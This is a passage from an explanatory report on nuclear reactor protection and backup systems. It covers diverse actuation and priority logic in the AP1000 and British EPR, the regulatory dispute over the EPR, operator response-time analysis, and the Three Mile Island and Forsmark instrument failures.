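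The second uses the diverse actuation system. According to the *AP1000 Design Control Document*, its manual controls connect "directly to the final loads", meaning the equipment that carries out the action. The wires bypass both the protection system's cabinets and the backup's automatic logic. When an operator uses a control, current flows through them to a separate set of actuation devices, which open the tank valves and stop the reactor coolant pumps. The backup has a separate battery-backed power supply so that it doesn't lose power together with the computers.

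A manual trip has to interrupt a current, so its contacts go in series with the main circuit. A manual start is wired in parallel because it has to supply a current that the computers have failed to send. The parallel connection can start equipment that the computers have left off, but it can't stop the computers from sending a harmful command.

Before an AP1000 can operate, its builders must show that the manual backup is separate, using a test set out in the *AP1000 Design Control Document*. Technicians disconnect power from the protection system and from any multiplexers, which combine many control room signals on one line. They also disable the backup's automatic outputs. They then use the manual controls and check that the field breakers open and the other command signals appear.

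This is good evidence that the backup works when the main computers have stopped running, but it doesn't show what happens when they are running and sending the wrong commands.

### When two systems send opposite commands

A single valve may receive commands from the protection system, a safety switch, the normal control system and a diverse backup. Priority logic, the last circuit before the valve, selects which command takes effect.

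The simplest conflict is between a safety command and a normal operating command. Suppose an operator at an ordinary computer screen sends a command to close a cooling valve, and the protection system then sends a command to open it. In the AP1000, automatic safety commands and safety-related manual controls both take priority over the ordinary screen controls, so the valve opens.

The component interface module applies this rule. Lunz (2019), a director of safety systems at Westinghouse, says it lets operators use the normal controls day to day but ensures that safety functions override them in an accident. Each module handles the signals for a single component and has its own switches for local operation.

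Conflicting commands are harder to resolve when the protection system is wrong. Suppose a software fault makes it send a close command to a cooling valve while the backup sends an open command. The backup is often not safety-related, so a rule that always gave priority to the higher safety class would close the valve. Designers can instead give priority to the command that moves the valve to its safe position, whichever system sends it. The table compares the two rules for a valve that should be open in an accident.

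| Protection system's command | Backup's command | If the higher safety class wins | If the safe position wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | None | Open | Open |
| None | Open | Open | Open |
| Close | Open | Close | Open |
| Open | Close | Open | Open |

The rules differ only in the third case, the one the backup is meant to handle. The AP1000's backup can move equipment only in the direction that starts the safety function, so it cannot cause the fourth case.

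Favoring the safe position works only if the same position is safe in every accident. For some valves, such as those that feed a steam generator, the safe position depends on which accident is happening. If the computers can no longer identify the accident reliably, the operators have to choose the position, and they need a control that the computers can't override.

### How the priority circuit becomes a weak point

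Priority logic is downstream of the automatic system, the backup system and the operator's switch, so one defect in it could block commands from all three. Plants also use many copies of the same module, so a design defect would be present in every division.

One defense is to keep the circuit simple enough to test completely. This is realistic for a module with a few on-off inputs, but timers, memory and network connections add many more cases to test.

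The AP1000's module uses a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose internal circuits engineers configure for a particular job. An FPGA needs no operating system and doesn't have to run a list of instructions, so it can be simpler than a computer. However, engineers usually describe its circuits in a programming-like language, and they can make mistakes in doing so. The NRC therefore counts such logic as software when it considers common-cause failures. Lunz reports that Westinghouse has extensively tested and verified the module, but this doesn't necessarily mean it has tested every possible case.

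Designers can also route the backup around the priority module. In the AP1000, the module is part of the protection system, so wires that bypass the protection cabinets should bypass it as well. Designers can instead use priority modules of more than one design, as the developers of the British EPR eventually proposed.

### The dispute over the EPR

The EPR's developers, the French companies EDF and Areva, originally planned to back up one computer system with another. The main protection system used the Teleperm XS platform, and the backup used SPPA-T2000. In April 2009 Britain's regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), warned that this arrangement could prevent the design's approval.

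HSE's *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture* (2009), the letter that opened the dispute, calls the design "overly complex". The same company had originally developed both platforms, and the two systems were closely connected. Less important systems could also send data into the protection system, including signals that permitted or blocked its actions. British practice was usually to let information flow only out of a safety system.

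The manual controls were a particular weakness. None of those in the control room were Class 1, the highest British safety class. The control room's backup panel connected to the protection system through a data link, and manual commands for reactor trip and emergency cooling appeared to pass through Class 3 computers. An operator responding to a computer failure might therefore have had to rely on other computers built to a lower standard.

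HSE also doubted the reliability figures. The developers assumed that the main system would fail once in 100,000 demands and the backup once in 10,000. If they failed independently, both would fail together with a probability of

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹

or once in a billion demands. The standards that HSE cited normally limited claims for a computer-based system to one failure in 10,000, ten times less reliable than the figure for the main system. By the statistical method used to test protection software, showing one failure in 100,000 with 99 percent confidence would take about 460,000 successful demands in a row.

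The combined figure was even harder to defend because it assumed that the two systems shared no causes of failure. If just 1 percent of the main system's failures also disabled the backup, the shared failures alone would have a probability of

10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷

which is 100 times the claimed total. The developers had little room to lower their claims. Their own study suggested that more credible figures would bring the plant's estimated risk close to, or above, a basic British safety limit.

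HSE suggested a hardware backup as a possible solution and pointed out that the design of Finland's Olkiluoto 3 already included one. This made it hard to argue that such a backup was impractical for an EPR.

On November 2, 2009, the British, French and Finnish regulators took the unusual step of jointly criticizing the design of the EPR's control and safety systems. The *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009), published by the French regulator ASN, states that the original design "doesn't comply with the independence principle". A safety system that protects against the failure of a control system should not fail with it, but the EPR's two systems had too many complex connections. The developers had agreed to change the design, and the regulators allowed different solutions in different countries.

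Areva replied that nobody had questioned the reactor's actual safety, according to World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems*. But the regulators had described the issue as making sure that the safety systems were adequate, which differs only slightly from questioning the reactor's safety. Changes were harder to make in Finland and France, where construction was well under way, than in Britain, where it had not begun.

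In Britain, EDF and Areva agreed to add a hardwired backup to the EPR, and the regulator closed the issue in November 2010, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *EPR clears UK I&C regulatory issue*. But the agreement did not settle the design. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over HSE's nuclear work in 2011, still lacked details of the new system, as its *Design Information for Non-Computerised Safety System Required* shows.

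ONR later concluded that the design's control systems were adequate for construction in Britain. ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) lists the changes that answered the original concerns. The developers had:

- reduced the reliability they claimed for the computer systems
- added the non-computerized backup
- made network communication from the protection system one-way
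- provided Class 1 displays and manual controls.

These changes dealt with the problem much more thoroughly than a second set of software would have. ONR still based its conclusion partly on plans, because the developers had not yet done the detailed design. They had also needed to revise the safety case because the version of SPPA-T2000 they first proposed was becoming obsolete before construction of the British plant began.

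### What the AP1000 and British EPR backups can do

EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* describes the backup that resulted from the dispute. The backup is meant to bring the plant to a stable, safe state after a total loss of the computerized controls and keep it there until the computers recover. The AP1000's backup has a similar purpose but is built differently.

| | AP1000 | British EPR |
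|---|---|---|
| Technology | Electronics different from the main system's, possibly with software; hardwired manual controls | Non-computerized electronic modules; hardwired manual controls |
| Automatic actions | Trips the reactor and turbine, starts the passive heat exchanger and borated tanks, stops the coolant pumps, closes some containment pipes and starts containment cooling | Trips the reactor and turbine and starts some engineered safety features |
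| Manual actions | 13 functions, including all the automatic ones and four stages of pressure relief | Reactor trip and the other commands needed to reach and hold a stable state |
| Sensors | Separate from those of the protection and control systems | Signals arrive through equipment that also serves other systems |
| Redundancy | Two automatic subsystems, which must agree | Four divisions |
| Safety class | Not safety-related | Class 2 |

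The automatic part of the AP1000's backup can include software. Tuite and Carvajal report in *Development, Application and Licensing of FPGA Based Safety Systems* that Westinghouse used FPGAs for the backup at Sanmen and Haiyang, the first two AP1000 sites in China. The manual controls bypass these chips, so a chip defect should not disable those controls.

A strength of the AP1000's design is that its backup has its own 16 sensors, which measure water levels, temperatures and the voltage of the motor-generators. In the British EPR, by contrast, the various systems share the equipment that converts sensor signals into a form they can use. A fault there could mislead both the computers and the non-computerized backup, even if the backup's own logic was working. ONR reports that the developers later proposed a second, different design for this signal equipment and for the priority modules.

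A backup doesn't have to do everything that the main system does. Westinghouse used risk analysis to choose the backup's functions. Zhan and Zhang, at a nuclear design institute in Shanghai, did the same for an AP1000-type plant by comparing how much different initiating events contributed to the risk of core damage. This keeps the backup small, but it may lack functions needed for events that the risk model leaves out.

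The AP1000 is still a current design. The NRC updated and renewed its certification in October 2026, according to POWER's *NRC Updates AP1000 Reactor Design Certification* (2026).

### Sizewell B, the APR1400 and the ESBWR

Sizewell B, which began operating in 1995, has a computerized primary protection system and a secondary system made of magnetic logic devices called laddics. A laddic is a ladder-shaped piece of magnetic material wound with wires. It contains no software and passes electrical pulses only when the right inputs are present. Like the AP1000, Sizewell B also has a hardwired manual reactor trip.

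Unlike the AP1000's backup, Sizewell B's secondary system belongs to the highest safety class. For the most frequent faults, HSE gives the claimed reliability as one failure in 10,000 demands for the computers alone and one in 10 million for both systems together. The secondary system must therefore fail in no more than one of every 1,000 cases in which the computers have failed. This is demanding, but much easier to support than the EPR's original claim of one failure in a billion.

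South Korea's APR1400 has an automatic backup that can trip the reactor and start auxiliary feedwater and emergency injection. In the version the NRC certified in 2019, the backup uses FPGAs and is not safety-related. Separate hardwired switches let operators start safety functions by hand. Commands from these switches join the main system's commands at the priority modules, so the manual path bypasses the protection computers but still relies on the modules.

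The ESBWR, a boiling water reactor that the NRC certified in 2014 but nobody has built, uses different digital platforms for its reactor trip system and its emergency cooling controls. A third digital system, which is not safety-related and has three redundant controllers, can automatically trip the reactor and start selected emergency cooling functions. Because this backup also runs on software, its value depends on how much that software differs from the main systems' software. Operators can also scram the reactor with switches that cut power without going through software.

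### CANDU's two ways to stop the reaction

In all these designs, a backup trip still depends on the same control rods. CANDU reactors, a Canadian type that uses heavy water, have two complete shutdown systems that work by different physical means.

The first shutdown system drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core from above, with springs to speed their fall. The second uses high-pressure helium to force a solution of gadolinium, a strong neutron absorber, into the heavy water surrounding the fuel channels. The solution enters through horizontal nozzles, so damage that bends the vertical rod guides is less likely to block it. Each system has its own sensors and trips when two of its three instrument channels signal a trip. Operators can trigger either system by hand.

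Both are full safety systems, and either can shut down the reactor alone. Canadian regulators expect each to be unavailable no more than one-thousandth of the time. If the two were completely independent, both would be unavailable at once at most a millionth of the time.

The case for this extra protection is unusually strong in CANDU reactors because the chain reaction speeds up when their cooling water boils away, whereas in most other water-cooled reactors it slows down. A large leak combined with a failure to shut down could therefore damage the core very quickly.

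Triggering the second system by mistake is expensive because operators have to clean the gadolinium out of the heavy water before they can restart. Having a second system also doesn't eliminate software problems. At the Darlington plant in Ontario, computers make the trip decisions in both systems, and concerns about their software held up licensing around 1990. Different software for each system reduces the risk of a shared fault, but the operators' manual trips remain valuable.

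### Putting the diversity inside the main system

NuScale, a US company that designs small reactors, uses two types of FPGA in its protection system instead of a separate automatic backup. The two types store their configurations differently and need different design tools. Each type is used in two of the four sensor groups and in one of the two divisions that act on their signals.

This can work because a trip requires votes from only two of the four groups. If a defect in one type of chip prevents two groups from signaling a trip, the other two can still provide the votes needed, and the unaffected division can act on them. But if one of the remaining groups had also failed, only one vote would be left and the reactor would not trip automatically.

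The opposite fault, in which a defect makes both groups of one type signal a trip at the same time, is more likely to cause a false trip because those two groups would supply the two votes by themselves. For a reactor trip, a false trip is usually better than a failure to trip.

With internal diversity, the plant doesn't need a second set of sensors, cabinets and cables, and it avoids adding another system that can start equipment by mistake. The NRC has approved the design and recognizes in its guidance that a single digital system may use different solutions in different parts. The main limitation is that both types of chip follow the same requirements, so a mistake in the requirements would affect both.

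NuScale also provides hardwired manual switches. Their signals enter downstream of the FPGAs, at a priority circuit made of simple, non-programmable parts, so operators can still act if both types of FPGA fail.

### Replacing the controls at a working plant

This problem is harder for older plants because they have to fit new equipment into an existing building. Limerick, a Pennsylvania plant with two boiling water reactors, is a leading US example. In 2022 its owner, Constellation, asked the NRC for permission to replace the analog controls for reactor trip, containment isolation and emergency cooling with one digital protection system. The proposed system uses Westinghouse's Common Q platform, which also runs the AP1000's protection system.

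Combining these functions leaves the plant with less aging equipment to maintain. It also exposes all the functions to the same software faults, so Limerick's plan includes a diverse protection system on another platform. The wiring of the manual controls now matters more, because a switch that once acted on one set of relays could come to depend on the same computers as everything else.

### Do backups cause more trouble than they prevent?

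A backup costs money, takes up space and needs testing. It also connects to pumps and valves that the plant may need at any moment, and a fault in the backup could operate them when nothing is wrong.

The most direct way to limit false actuations is to require agreement, so both of the AP1000's automatic subsystems must call for an action before the backup sends a command. Suppose each subsystem independently has a 1 percent chance of missing a real demand and a 1 percent chance of raising a false alarm.

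| | Missed actions per million demands | False actions per million opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| One subsystem | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Two out of two | 19,900 | 100 |

Requiring agreement makes false actions 100 times rarer but missed actions nearly twice as common. This would be a poor trade-off for the main protection system, but it is more reasonable for a backup, because the plant needs the backup only when the main system has already failed, while a false action could happen on any day.

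The AP1000's backup also sends no current until it acts, so a loss of power or a broken wire won't start equipment. The British EPR mixes the two approaches. Its backup signals change to their tripped state when they lose power, up to the point where the divisions vote, but the final commands to breakers and pumps need power. Each division's logic has two parallel trains to limit false commands, and a repeating clock signal helps reveal hidden faults.

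Designers also choose the backup's trip limits and delays so that the main system acts first. In the AP1000, the backup should start equipment automatically only if the protection system has failed to control the situation. In the British EPR, operators also have to confirm manual commands with a separate release button to guard against accidental ones.

Technicians bypass the AP1000 backup's normal activation function while they test or repair it, so that the work doesn't send an accidental start command. The automatic backup is unavailable during this time.

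Analysts disagree about how much attention false actuations deserve. Burzynski (2020), in *Treatment of Spurious Actuations in Branch Technical Position 7-19*, objected to an NRC draft that would have asked plants to consider false actuations caused by shared faults in equipment that isn't safety-related. He argued that the NRC had no clear legal basis for this where the equipment had no direct connection to safety systems. He also complained that analysts had an agreed method for studying cases where protection fails to act, but not for studying false actuations.

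The complaint about methods is reasonable, since a control system with many outputs could produce an enormous number of false combinations. But his legal argument gives little reason to exempt a diverse backup, because he accepted that the relevant clauses apply to equipment that can directly operate safety components, as a backup does.

The simpler backups that US plants added under the 1984 ATWS rule caused fewer false trips than analysts had predicted. A full backup for a digital protection system has more functions and connections, so it may not do as well. *Advanced Generation* (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2019), by a Westinghouse director, calls the AP1000's backup "relatively small".

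The objection about complexity is strongest when the backup exchanges a lot of information with the main system. The regulators' main complaint about the EPR was the connections between its systems, and the solution removed some of those connections while adding another system. A small backup with its own sensors and one-way links can make a plant easier to analyze, even though it adds equipment.

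Some actions are so disruptive that designers may prefer not to automate them in the backup. The AP1000's backup can trip the reactor and open the borated tanks automatically, but operators have to use it by hand to open the pressure-relief valves and start the later stages of injection. A false automatic command from the backup therefore can't release reactor coolant through those valves. However, if the protection system fails during a large leak, the operators have to recognize that these actions are needed and take them in time.

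## When is there enough time to rely on a person?

Regulators accept a safety analysis that relies on operator action if the time available is more than any crew is likely to need, plus some for correcting mistakes. A small leak may leave operators half an hour or more, but the largest pipe breaks leave so little time that designers usually have to automate the response.

### Time available and time required

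The time available runs from the first cue that something is wrong until harm would occur if nobody acted. Engineers calculate it by simulating the plant. The time required is how long operators take to notice the cue, work out what is happening, choose a response, carry it out and check that it worked. It includes travel if someone has to leave the control room.

A failure of the digital protection system can reduce the time operators have to act and increase the time they need. Suppose a leak would damage the core after 30 minutes. If the usual alarm fails and operators first see the problem on another display after eight minutes, they have 22 minutes left. They may also need longer to diagnose the leak, because some displays may be blank or wrong.

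A safety analysis needs to show that a manual action is both feasible and reliable. In its 2007 guidance on manual actions during fires, the NRC calls an action feasible if people can complete it within the time available, and reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly, in varying conditions, with a high success rate. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown only that the action is feasible.

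### How the NRC tests a claim

The NRC's current method began as Appendix 18-A of the Standard Review Plan, the handbook its staff use to judge applications. The agency issued the final version in *Manual Operator Actions in Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses* (2014), which covered manual actions that back up digital systems. The NRC (2016) then replaced the appendix with a similar attachment to chapter 18 that covers manual safety actions in general. The NRC's 2024 guidance on digital failures still refers reviewers to that chapter.

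The method has four phases, illustrated here with hypothetical numbers. Suppose a digital failure coincides with a leak, and operators have 20 minutes to start a pump by hand.

For the analysis, the applicant lists every step, from acknowledging the alarm to starting the pump, and estimates how long each takes. It can interview operators, study past events, build mock-ups or ask a panel of experts, though with a panel it must guard against the experts' biases. The applicant may count only on alarms, displays and controls that still work after the failure, and must either assume the smallest crew the plant's license allows or add the time needed to call in more people.

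Suppose the estimate comes to 12 minutes. The applicant then adds a margin for uncertainty. One acceptable margin is the longest time that operators would need to recover from any single plausible mistake, such as choosing the wrong procedure. If that is six minutes, the total is

12 + 6 = 18 minutes

which is within the 20 minutes available. But the gap between the time available and the time required is only eight minutes. When the gap is less than 30 minutes, NRC reviewers look more closely. There is no length of time beyond which they automatically accept a manual action, since a crew with hours to spare could still misread the situation or lack a working control.

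In **preliminary validation**, a separate team of operators, engineers and human factors specialists checks the estimate, for instance by walking through the steps or using a partial simulator. If the gap is under 30 minutes, the team should use at least two methods. The NRC recommends this phase for complex modifications and new designs because failing the next phase would mean changing the design late in licensing.

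**Full simulator validation.** At an operating plant, every crew carries out the task in real time on a simulator that matches its own control room. The scenarios include various digital failures and faulty displays. The crews must meet two criteria:

- Their average time is no longer than the estimate.
- Each crew's time, plus the margin, is less than the time available.

Suppose six crews take 9, 10, 11, 12, 12 and 15 minutes. Their average is 11.5 minutes, which meets the first criterion. The slowest crew's time plus the margin is 21 minutes, so the action fails the second, even though every crew finished with at least five minutes to spare. The applicant would have to change the design or the way operators respond. If the applicant could not find a manual action that worked, it should consider automation.

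Over the long term, the plant must track whether crews can still perform the action in time, though it doesn't have to repeat the full test. It must also prevent accidental changes to the procedure steps involved and train its design staff to recognize modifications that could slow the operators down.

This method judges each crew separately, which is a strength because an average could hide one dangerously slow crew. However, it tests too few crews to establish a low failure rate by counting successes. If ten crews all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing a rate below 1 percent would take about 300 trials without a failure. The recorded times provide more information than a count of successes, so much of the assurance comes from the margin between those times and the time available.

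For manual actions during a fire, the NRC accepts an initial demonstration by one randomly selected crew. The plant must then show that there is extra time to cover slower crews and conditions that a drill can't reproduce, such as thick smoke.

### Ten minutes, thirty minutes and other fixed times

Safety analysts have often used standard response times instead of measuring how long each action takes. The best-known US source is the American Nuclear Society's standard ANSI/ANS-58.8. An early edition, ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), set out how to decide whether an action could be left to operators or had to be automated.

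*A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) lists the times from the 1994 edition. These times came from simulator measurements of crews at various pressurized water reactors, sponsored by EPRI and Westinghouse. In the table, *n* is the number of separate manipulations, such as closing a valve, and each one adds a minute.

| How often the event is expected | Diagnosis | Action | Total for one manipulation |
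|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 min | 1 + *n* min | 7 min |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 min | 3 + *n* min | 14 min |
| Once in 100 to 1 million years | 20 min | 5 + *n* min | 26 min |

According to GlobalSpec's summary of an earlier edition of the standard, these are minimum times that a designer had to allow and were not meant as predictions of how fast a crew would act. They are estimates at the 95 percent level, which suggests that about one response in 20 would take longer.

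The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), reaffirmed in October 2024, supersedes the 1994 edition and covers how to calculate, validate and track response times. The NRC accepts the 1994 edition's way of dividing a task into parts but warns that its times may be inaccurate for digital control rooms, because they come from measurements on analog controls.

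A simpler rule is to assume that operators do nothing for the first 30 minutes. Regulators in Britain and Germany have used this figure as a general expectation, so automatic systems must handle events without operators until then. South Korean analysts made the same assumption for accidents other than loss of coolant, regardless of how common they were. Lee and colleagues, at a Korean engineering company, argue that this is too pessimistic for common events. The longer the analysis assumes operators do nothing, the worse the calculated consequences and the smaller the plant's apparent margin.

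A fixed half hour is not always enough, though. According to the 1994 times, a rare accident requiring six manipulations would take 31 minutes to handle.

US regulators have accepted shorter times for particular actions. At the Oconee plant in South Carolina, if one train of high-pressure injection fails to start, the safety analysis relies on operators to connect its pipes to another train within 10 minutes. The NRC approved this action in 1978. Unlike these limits, the 30-minute figure in the NRC's review method is a threshold for spare time, below which an action gets a closer review.

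### A leak with a missing alarm

These assumptions matter a lot for a break in the letdown line, a pipe that carries water out of the reactor's cooling system for purification, because the break drains coolant until someone isolates it. Lee and colleagues compare the safety analyses of the System 80, a US design, with those of Korean plants modeled on it. The NRC let the System 80 analysis assume that operators would act after 10 minutes, while the Korean analyses assumed 30 minutes for the same accident.

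Suppose this break happens while a digital failure is blocking the alarm that would normally reveal it, and operators notice the leak five minutes later on an independent display. Apart from the assumed five-minute delay, the times below come from the 1994 standard and apply to an event expected once in 10 to 100 years, with one valve to close.

| | Alarm works | Alarm fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe breaks | 0 min | 0 min |
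| Operators notice | 0 min | 5 min |
| Operators finish diagnosing the break | 10 min | 15 min |
| Valve is closed | 14 min | 19 min |

If the leak rate stays constant, the missing alarm increases the water lost by 36 percent. The total is 90 percent more than in an analysis that assumed the leak would stop after 10 minutes, but less than in one that assumed 30 minutes. The extra pessimism that Lee and colleagues object to could therefore be useful when the displays are unreliable, although it makes the plant look less safe in ordinary accidents.

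A few minutes matter far more after a large pipe break, which can drain most of a reactor's water in less than a minute. Duke, Oconee's owner, described the problem to the NRC in March 2003, when it was planning to replace the plant's protection and emergency cooling controls with digital ones. Its analysts assumed that a software fault disabled both new systems. The plant stayed within the acceptance limits in every case except a large loss-of-coolant accident, in which losing the automatic signal delayed low-pressure injection too long.

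Even the seven minutes that the 1994 standard allowed for common events would probably be too long in such an accident. Duke's project later included separate analog circuits that start high-pressure and low-pressure injection automatically. The time analysis showed that existing protection was enough for most of the accidents and that this one needed a faster backup.

### How often do operators fail?

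Operators can act quickly when the problem is clear and the response is familiar. At Salem, and in the case with the faulty circuit card, they responded within about half a minute. Both crews had a trip signal to alert them and a single switch to use.

A manual backup can depend heavily on working displays. The study of Westinghouse trip systems mentioned earlier gave operators only an even chance of tripping the reactor if they had no signal, though this figure was an assumption, not a measured rate.

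Analysts also use formulas that relate the chance of failure to the time available. One of these methods is called HCR/ORE, short for human cognitive reliability and operator reliability experiment. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* gives its formula for the chance that a crew doesn't respond in time:

P = 1 − Φ[ln(*T* / *T*½) / σ]

*T* is the time left to notice and diagnose the problem after subtracting the time needed to carry out the action. *T*½ is the median response time across crews, and σ measures how much response times vary between crews. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability.

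The table shows the chance of a late response for two illustrative values of σ, assuming the median response time is five minutes and the action takes two minutes.

| Time available | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 17% | 28% |
| 15 min | 2.8% | 12% |
| 20 min | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 30 min | 0.03% | 1.6% |

If σ is 0.5, losing five minutes of a 20-minute window makes failure more than five times as likely. Confusing displays could do even more harm. If they doubled the median response time to 10 minutes, the chance of failure in a 20-minute window would rise from 0.5 percent to 12 percent.

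The columns also show why very low estimates of human error deserve caution. The results for the two values of σ are fairly similar at 10 minutes but differ by a factor of about 55 at 30 minutes. To tell which value is right, analysts would need to observe many crews, including the few that respond unusually slowly. The formula also leaves out crews that respond promptly but do the wrong thing.

In the earlier example, where the digital system was certain to fail, even the lowest figure in the table, 0.03 percent, would be about 30 times the NRC's core-damage threshold.

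Other methods rely less on time. In THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, an analyst matches each task to the closest activity in a set of tables and looks up its error probability. This works best when the tables include a similar activity, which they may not for tasks involving on-screen controls or computerized procedures. Xing and Chang point out in *Application of Human Reliability Analysis to DI&C Control Room Modernization* that digital control rooms change operators' existing actions and introduce new ones. Error rates from older control rooms are therefore uncertain evidence of how well people would handle a digital failure in a new one.

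### Should the backup be a person or a machine?

The main argument for automating a backup is that people are slow and make more mistakes under pressure. The NRC warns that a heavy workload can delay a task until it is too late or cause operators to miss it. Even a crew that is performing well may have little capacity to handle another complication. In an accident like Oconee's large pipe break, better training would not help enough, because operators have too little time to diagnose anything.

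On the other hand, an automatic backup responds only to conditions that its designers anticipated. The Browns Ferry operators had no procedure for a partial scram but still got the stuck rods in, which is strong evidence that people can deal with surprises. However, they could safely take 14 minutes partly because that side of the core was already producing very little power.

Automation can also make people less effective as a backup. Bye, Julius and Boring (2022) discuss research that identifies three main difficulties with highly automated control rooms: operators know less about what the plant is doing, rely too much on the automation, and cannot easily see how it works. Older control rooms mostly automated gathering information and carrying out actions. Newer ones may also automate interpreting the information and deciding what to do, which operators would have to take over if the system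 failed. The NRC adds that people with too little to do may stop paying close attention.

These reasons justify designing automation carefully, but they only weakly support leaving urgent actions to people. If injection must start within a minute, even an operator who understands the plant perfectly cannot start it in time. People are better suited to actions that allow more time, especially where the right response depends on the accident. A plant can also automate an action and keep a manual control for it, but its crews then need regular practice with that control because they would rarely use it otherwise.

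## How can operators know the state of the plant if their screens are wrong?

Operators can still judge the state of the plant if some readings bypass the faulty equipment and the operators check those readings against one another. Otherwise, a manual switch is of little use, because a crew that wrongly believes a valve has closed has no reason to close it by hand. That mistake helped turn a minor fault at Three Mile Island into the worst accident at a US commercial nuclear plant.

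### The lamp at Three Mile Island

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, a pressurized water reactor in Pennsylvania, lost its feedwater at about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979. The coolant heated up and expanded. When its pressure reached 2,255 pounds per square inch, about 100 above normal, a relief valve opened as designed, and the reactor tripped. The pressure then fell, but the valve stuck open and kept releasing coolant.

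A lamp in the control room seemed to show that the relief valve had closed. According to the President's Commission that investigated the accident, the lamp showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The plant had added the lamp after the valve stuck open a year earlier, but the lamp could not show whether the valve was stuck.

The operators concluded that the valve was shut. They saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, and took this to mean that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency injection. But the reactor was losing water, and steam was forming in it. The leak continued for about 2 hours and 22 minutes, according to BTW Media, until operators closed a second valve in the same pipe. About half of the core melted.

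Several other readings pointed to a leak. The pipe beyond the valve was unusually hot, a sump in the containment was filling, radiation there was rising, and the reactor's pressure was falling. The lamp was only part of the problem. The commission also found that the operators' training had left them unprepared, and they did not understand what boiling in the core meant.

### Measuring the result instead of the command

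An indicator can show the command sent to a piece of equipment, the equipment's position, or the physical result. The Three Mile Island lamp showed the command. Even a correct position reading can mislead. At Browns Ferry, lights showed that the scram valves had opened, but 76 control rods had stopped partway.

After the accident, the NRC required plants to show the positions of the reactor's relief and safety valves in the control room, according to its *Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*. Plants could measure a valve's position directly or infer it from a reliable sign of flow through the valve.

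Operators can detect flow by its sound. EPRI describes sensors, similar to microphones, that technicians attach to the outside of a valve or its piping. *Acoustic monitoring of relief valve position* reports tests of the method on six types of valve under simulated plant conditions. The noise was 100 to 1,000 times greater with a valve open than shut, so the two states would be hard to confuse.

Wrong valve indications seem to be uncommon. In 1985, NRC staff searched plants' event reports and judged wrong indications too infrequent to justify relying only on readings taken at the valve itself. But the staff could find only errors that someone had noticed and reported, and even one error can matter a great deal, as it did at Three Mile Island.

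### Forsmark 1: half the instruments go dark

Operators at Forsmark 1, a Swedish boiling water reactor, faced a different problem on July 25, 2006, when many of their displays stopped working altogether. KSU (2007), the training company of Sweden's nuclear utilities, describes the event in detail.

Maintenance work in the switchyard outside the plant caused a short circuit. The plant disconnected from the main grid, and the voltage on its internal network briefly surged. Forsmark had four divisions, A to D, each with an uninterruptible power supply for its instruments. In these units, a rectifier charges a battery, and an inverter turns the battery's direct current into alternating current. The surge shut down the rectifiers and inverters in A and B, so their batteries could no longer feed the instruments. A bypass connected those instruments directly to the ordinary supply, but that supply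 also failed within seconds.

All four diesel generators started, but the equipment that connected each one to its division needed power from that division's uninterruptible supply, so the generators in A and B ran without delivering any electricity. The same fault had removed half of the emergency power and many of the displays that operators would use to diagnose the loss.

| Time after short circuit | Event |
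|---|---|
| 2 s | Uninterruptible supplies in A and B shut down |
| 24 to 37 s | Diesel generators connect in C and D, but not in A and B |
| 35 s | Loss of power to instruments in A and B triggers a full scram |
| 8 min | Neutron detectors show that the reactor has shut down |
| 14 min | Crew confirms that two of four auxiliary feedwater circuits are running |
| 22 min | Crew restores power to A and B by hand |
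| 23 min | Displays show that all control rods are in |
| 45 min | Crew completes a second full check and finds the reactor stable |

The de-energize-to-trip design worked well here, since the loss of instrument power caused the scram. But the crew had lost video screens, recorders and the position signals for half of the control rods. The neutron detectors still gave readings, which showed that the chain reaction had stopped, so the crew did not have to guess whether those rods had gone in.

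Divisions C and D kept the core cool. The water fell to 1.9 meters above the top of the fuel before the crew restored power from the control room and the level recovered. Swedish plants automate every action needed in the first 30 minutes, so the design did not require the crew to act that early.

KSU credits the crew's simulator training and written procedures. Training is KSU's business, so it has an interest in praising it, but the timeline supports its account. The shift manager worked through the emergency checks, called a short meeting, and restarted the checks once power returned because conditions had changed. However, the event report in the Laka Foundation archive states that staff had difficulty supervising the plant properly and that two pressure relief valves opened on false signals.

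The plant was also somewhat lucky. KSU thinks the supplies in C and D probably survived because of small differences in their circuits. If all four divisions had lost power, operators could have restored it by hand from the normal supply with a good margin. Core damage would have been very likely only if they had not begun within eight hours.

The Swedish regulator, SKI, required changes before a restart, including secure power for the control room displays, according to a message published by the electricity exchange Nord Pool (2006). The European Nuclear Society reports that the plant made its battery-backed network more resistant to disturbances, ensured that the diesel generators had a direct-current supply and corrected faulty indications that appeared when power failed.

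### Which readings must survive an accident

In the United States, General Design Criterion 13 requires instruments that cover accident conditions. Regulatory Guide 1.97 is the NRC's main guidance on how to provide them. Its current revision, announced in the NRC's *Criteria for Accident Monitoring Instrumentation for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), endorses the industry standard IEEE 497-2016 with some exceptions. The standard also covers severe accidents, and IEEE (2016) still lists it as active.

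The guide and the standard sort measurements, or variables, by what operators use them for. The examples in the table are typical for a pressurized water reactor.

| Type | Use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Deciding when to take planned manual actions that no automatic system performs | Radiation in a steam pipe, which helps identify a leaking steam generator |
| B | Checking the critical safety functions | Neutron level |
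| C | Detecting damage to the fuel cladding, reactor pressure boundary or containment | Hydrogen in the containment |
| D | Checking individual safety systems | Emergency injection flow |
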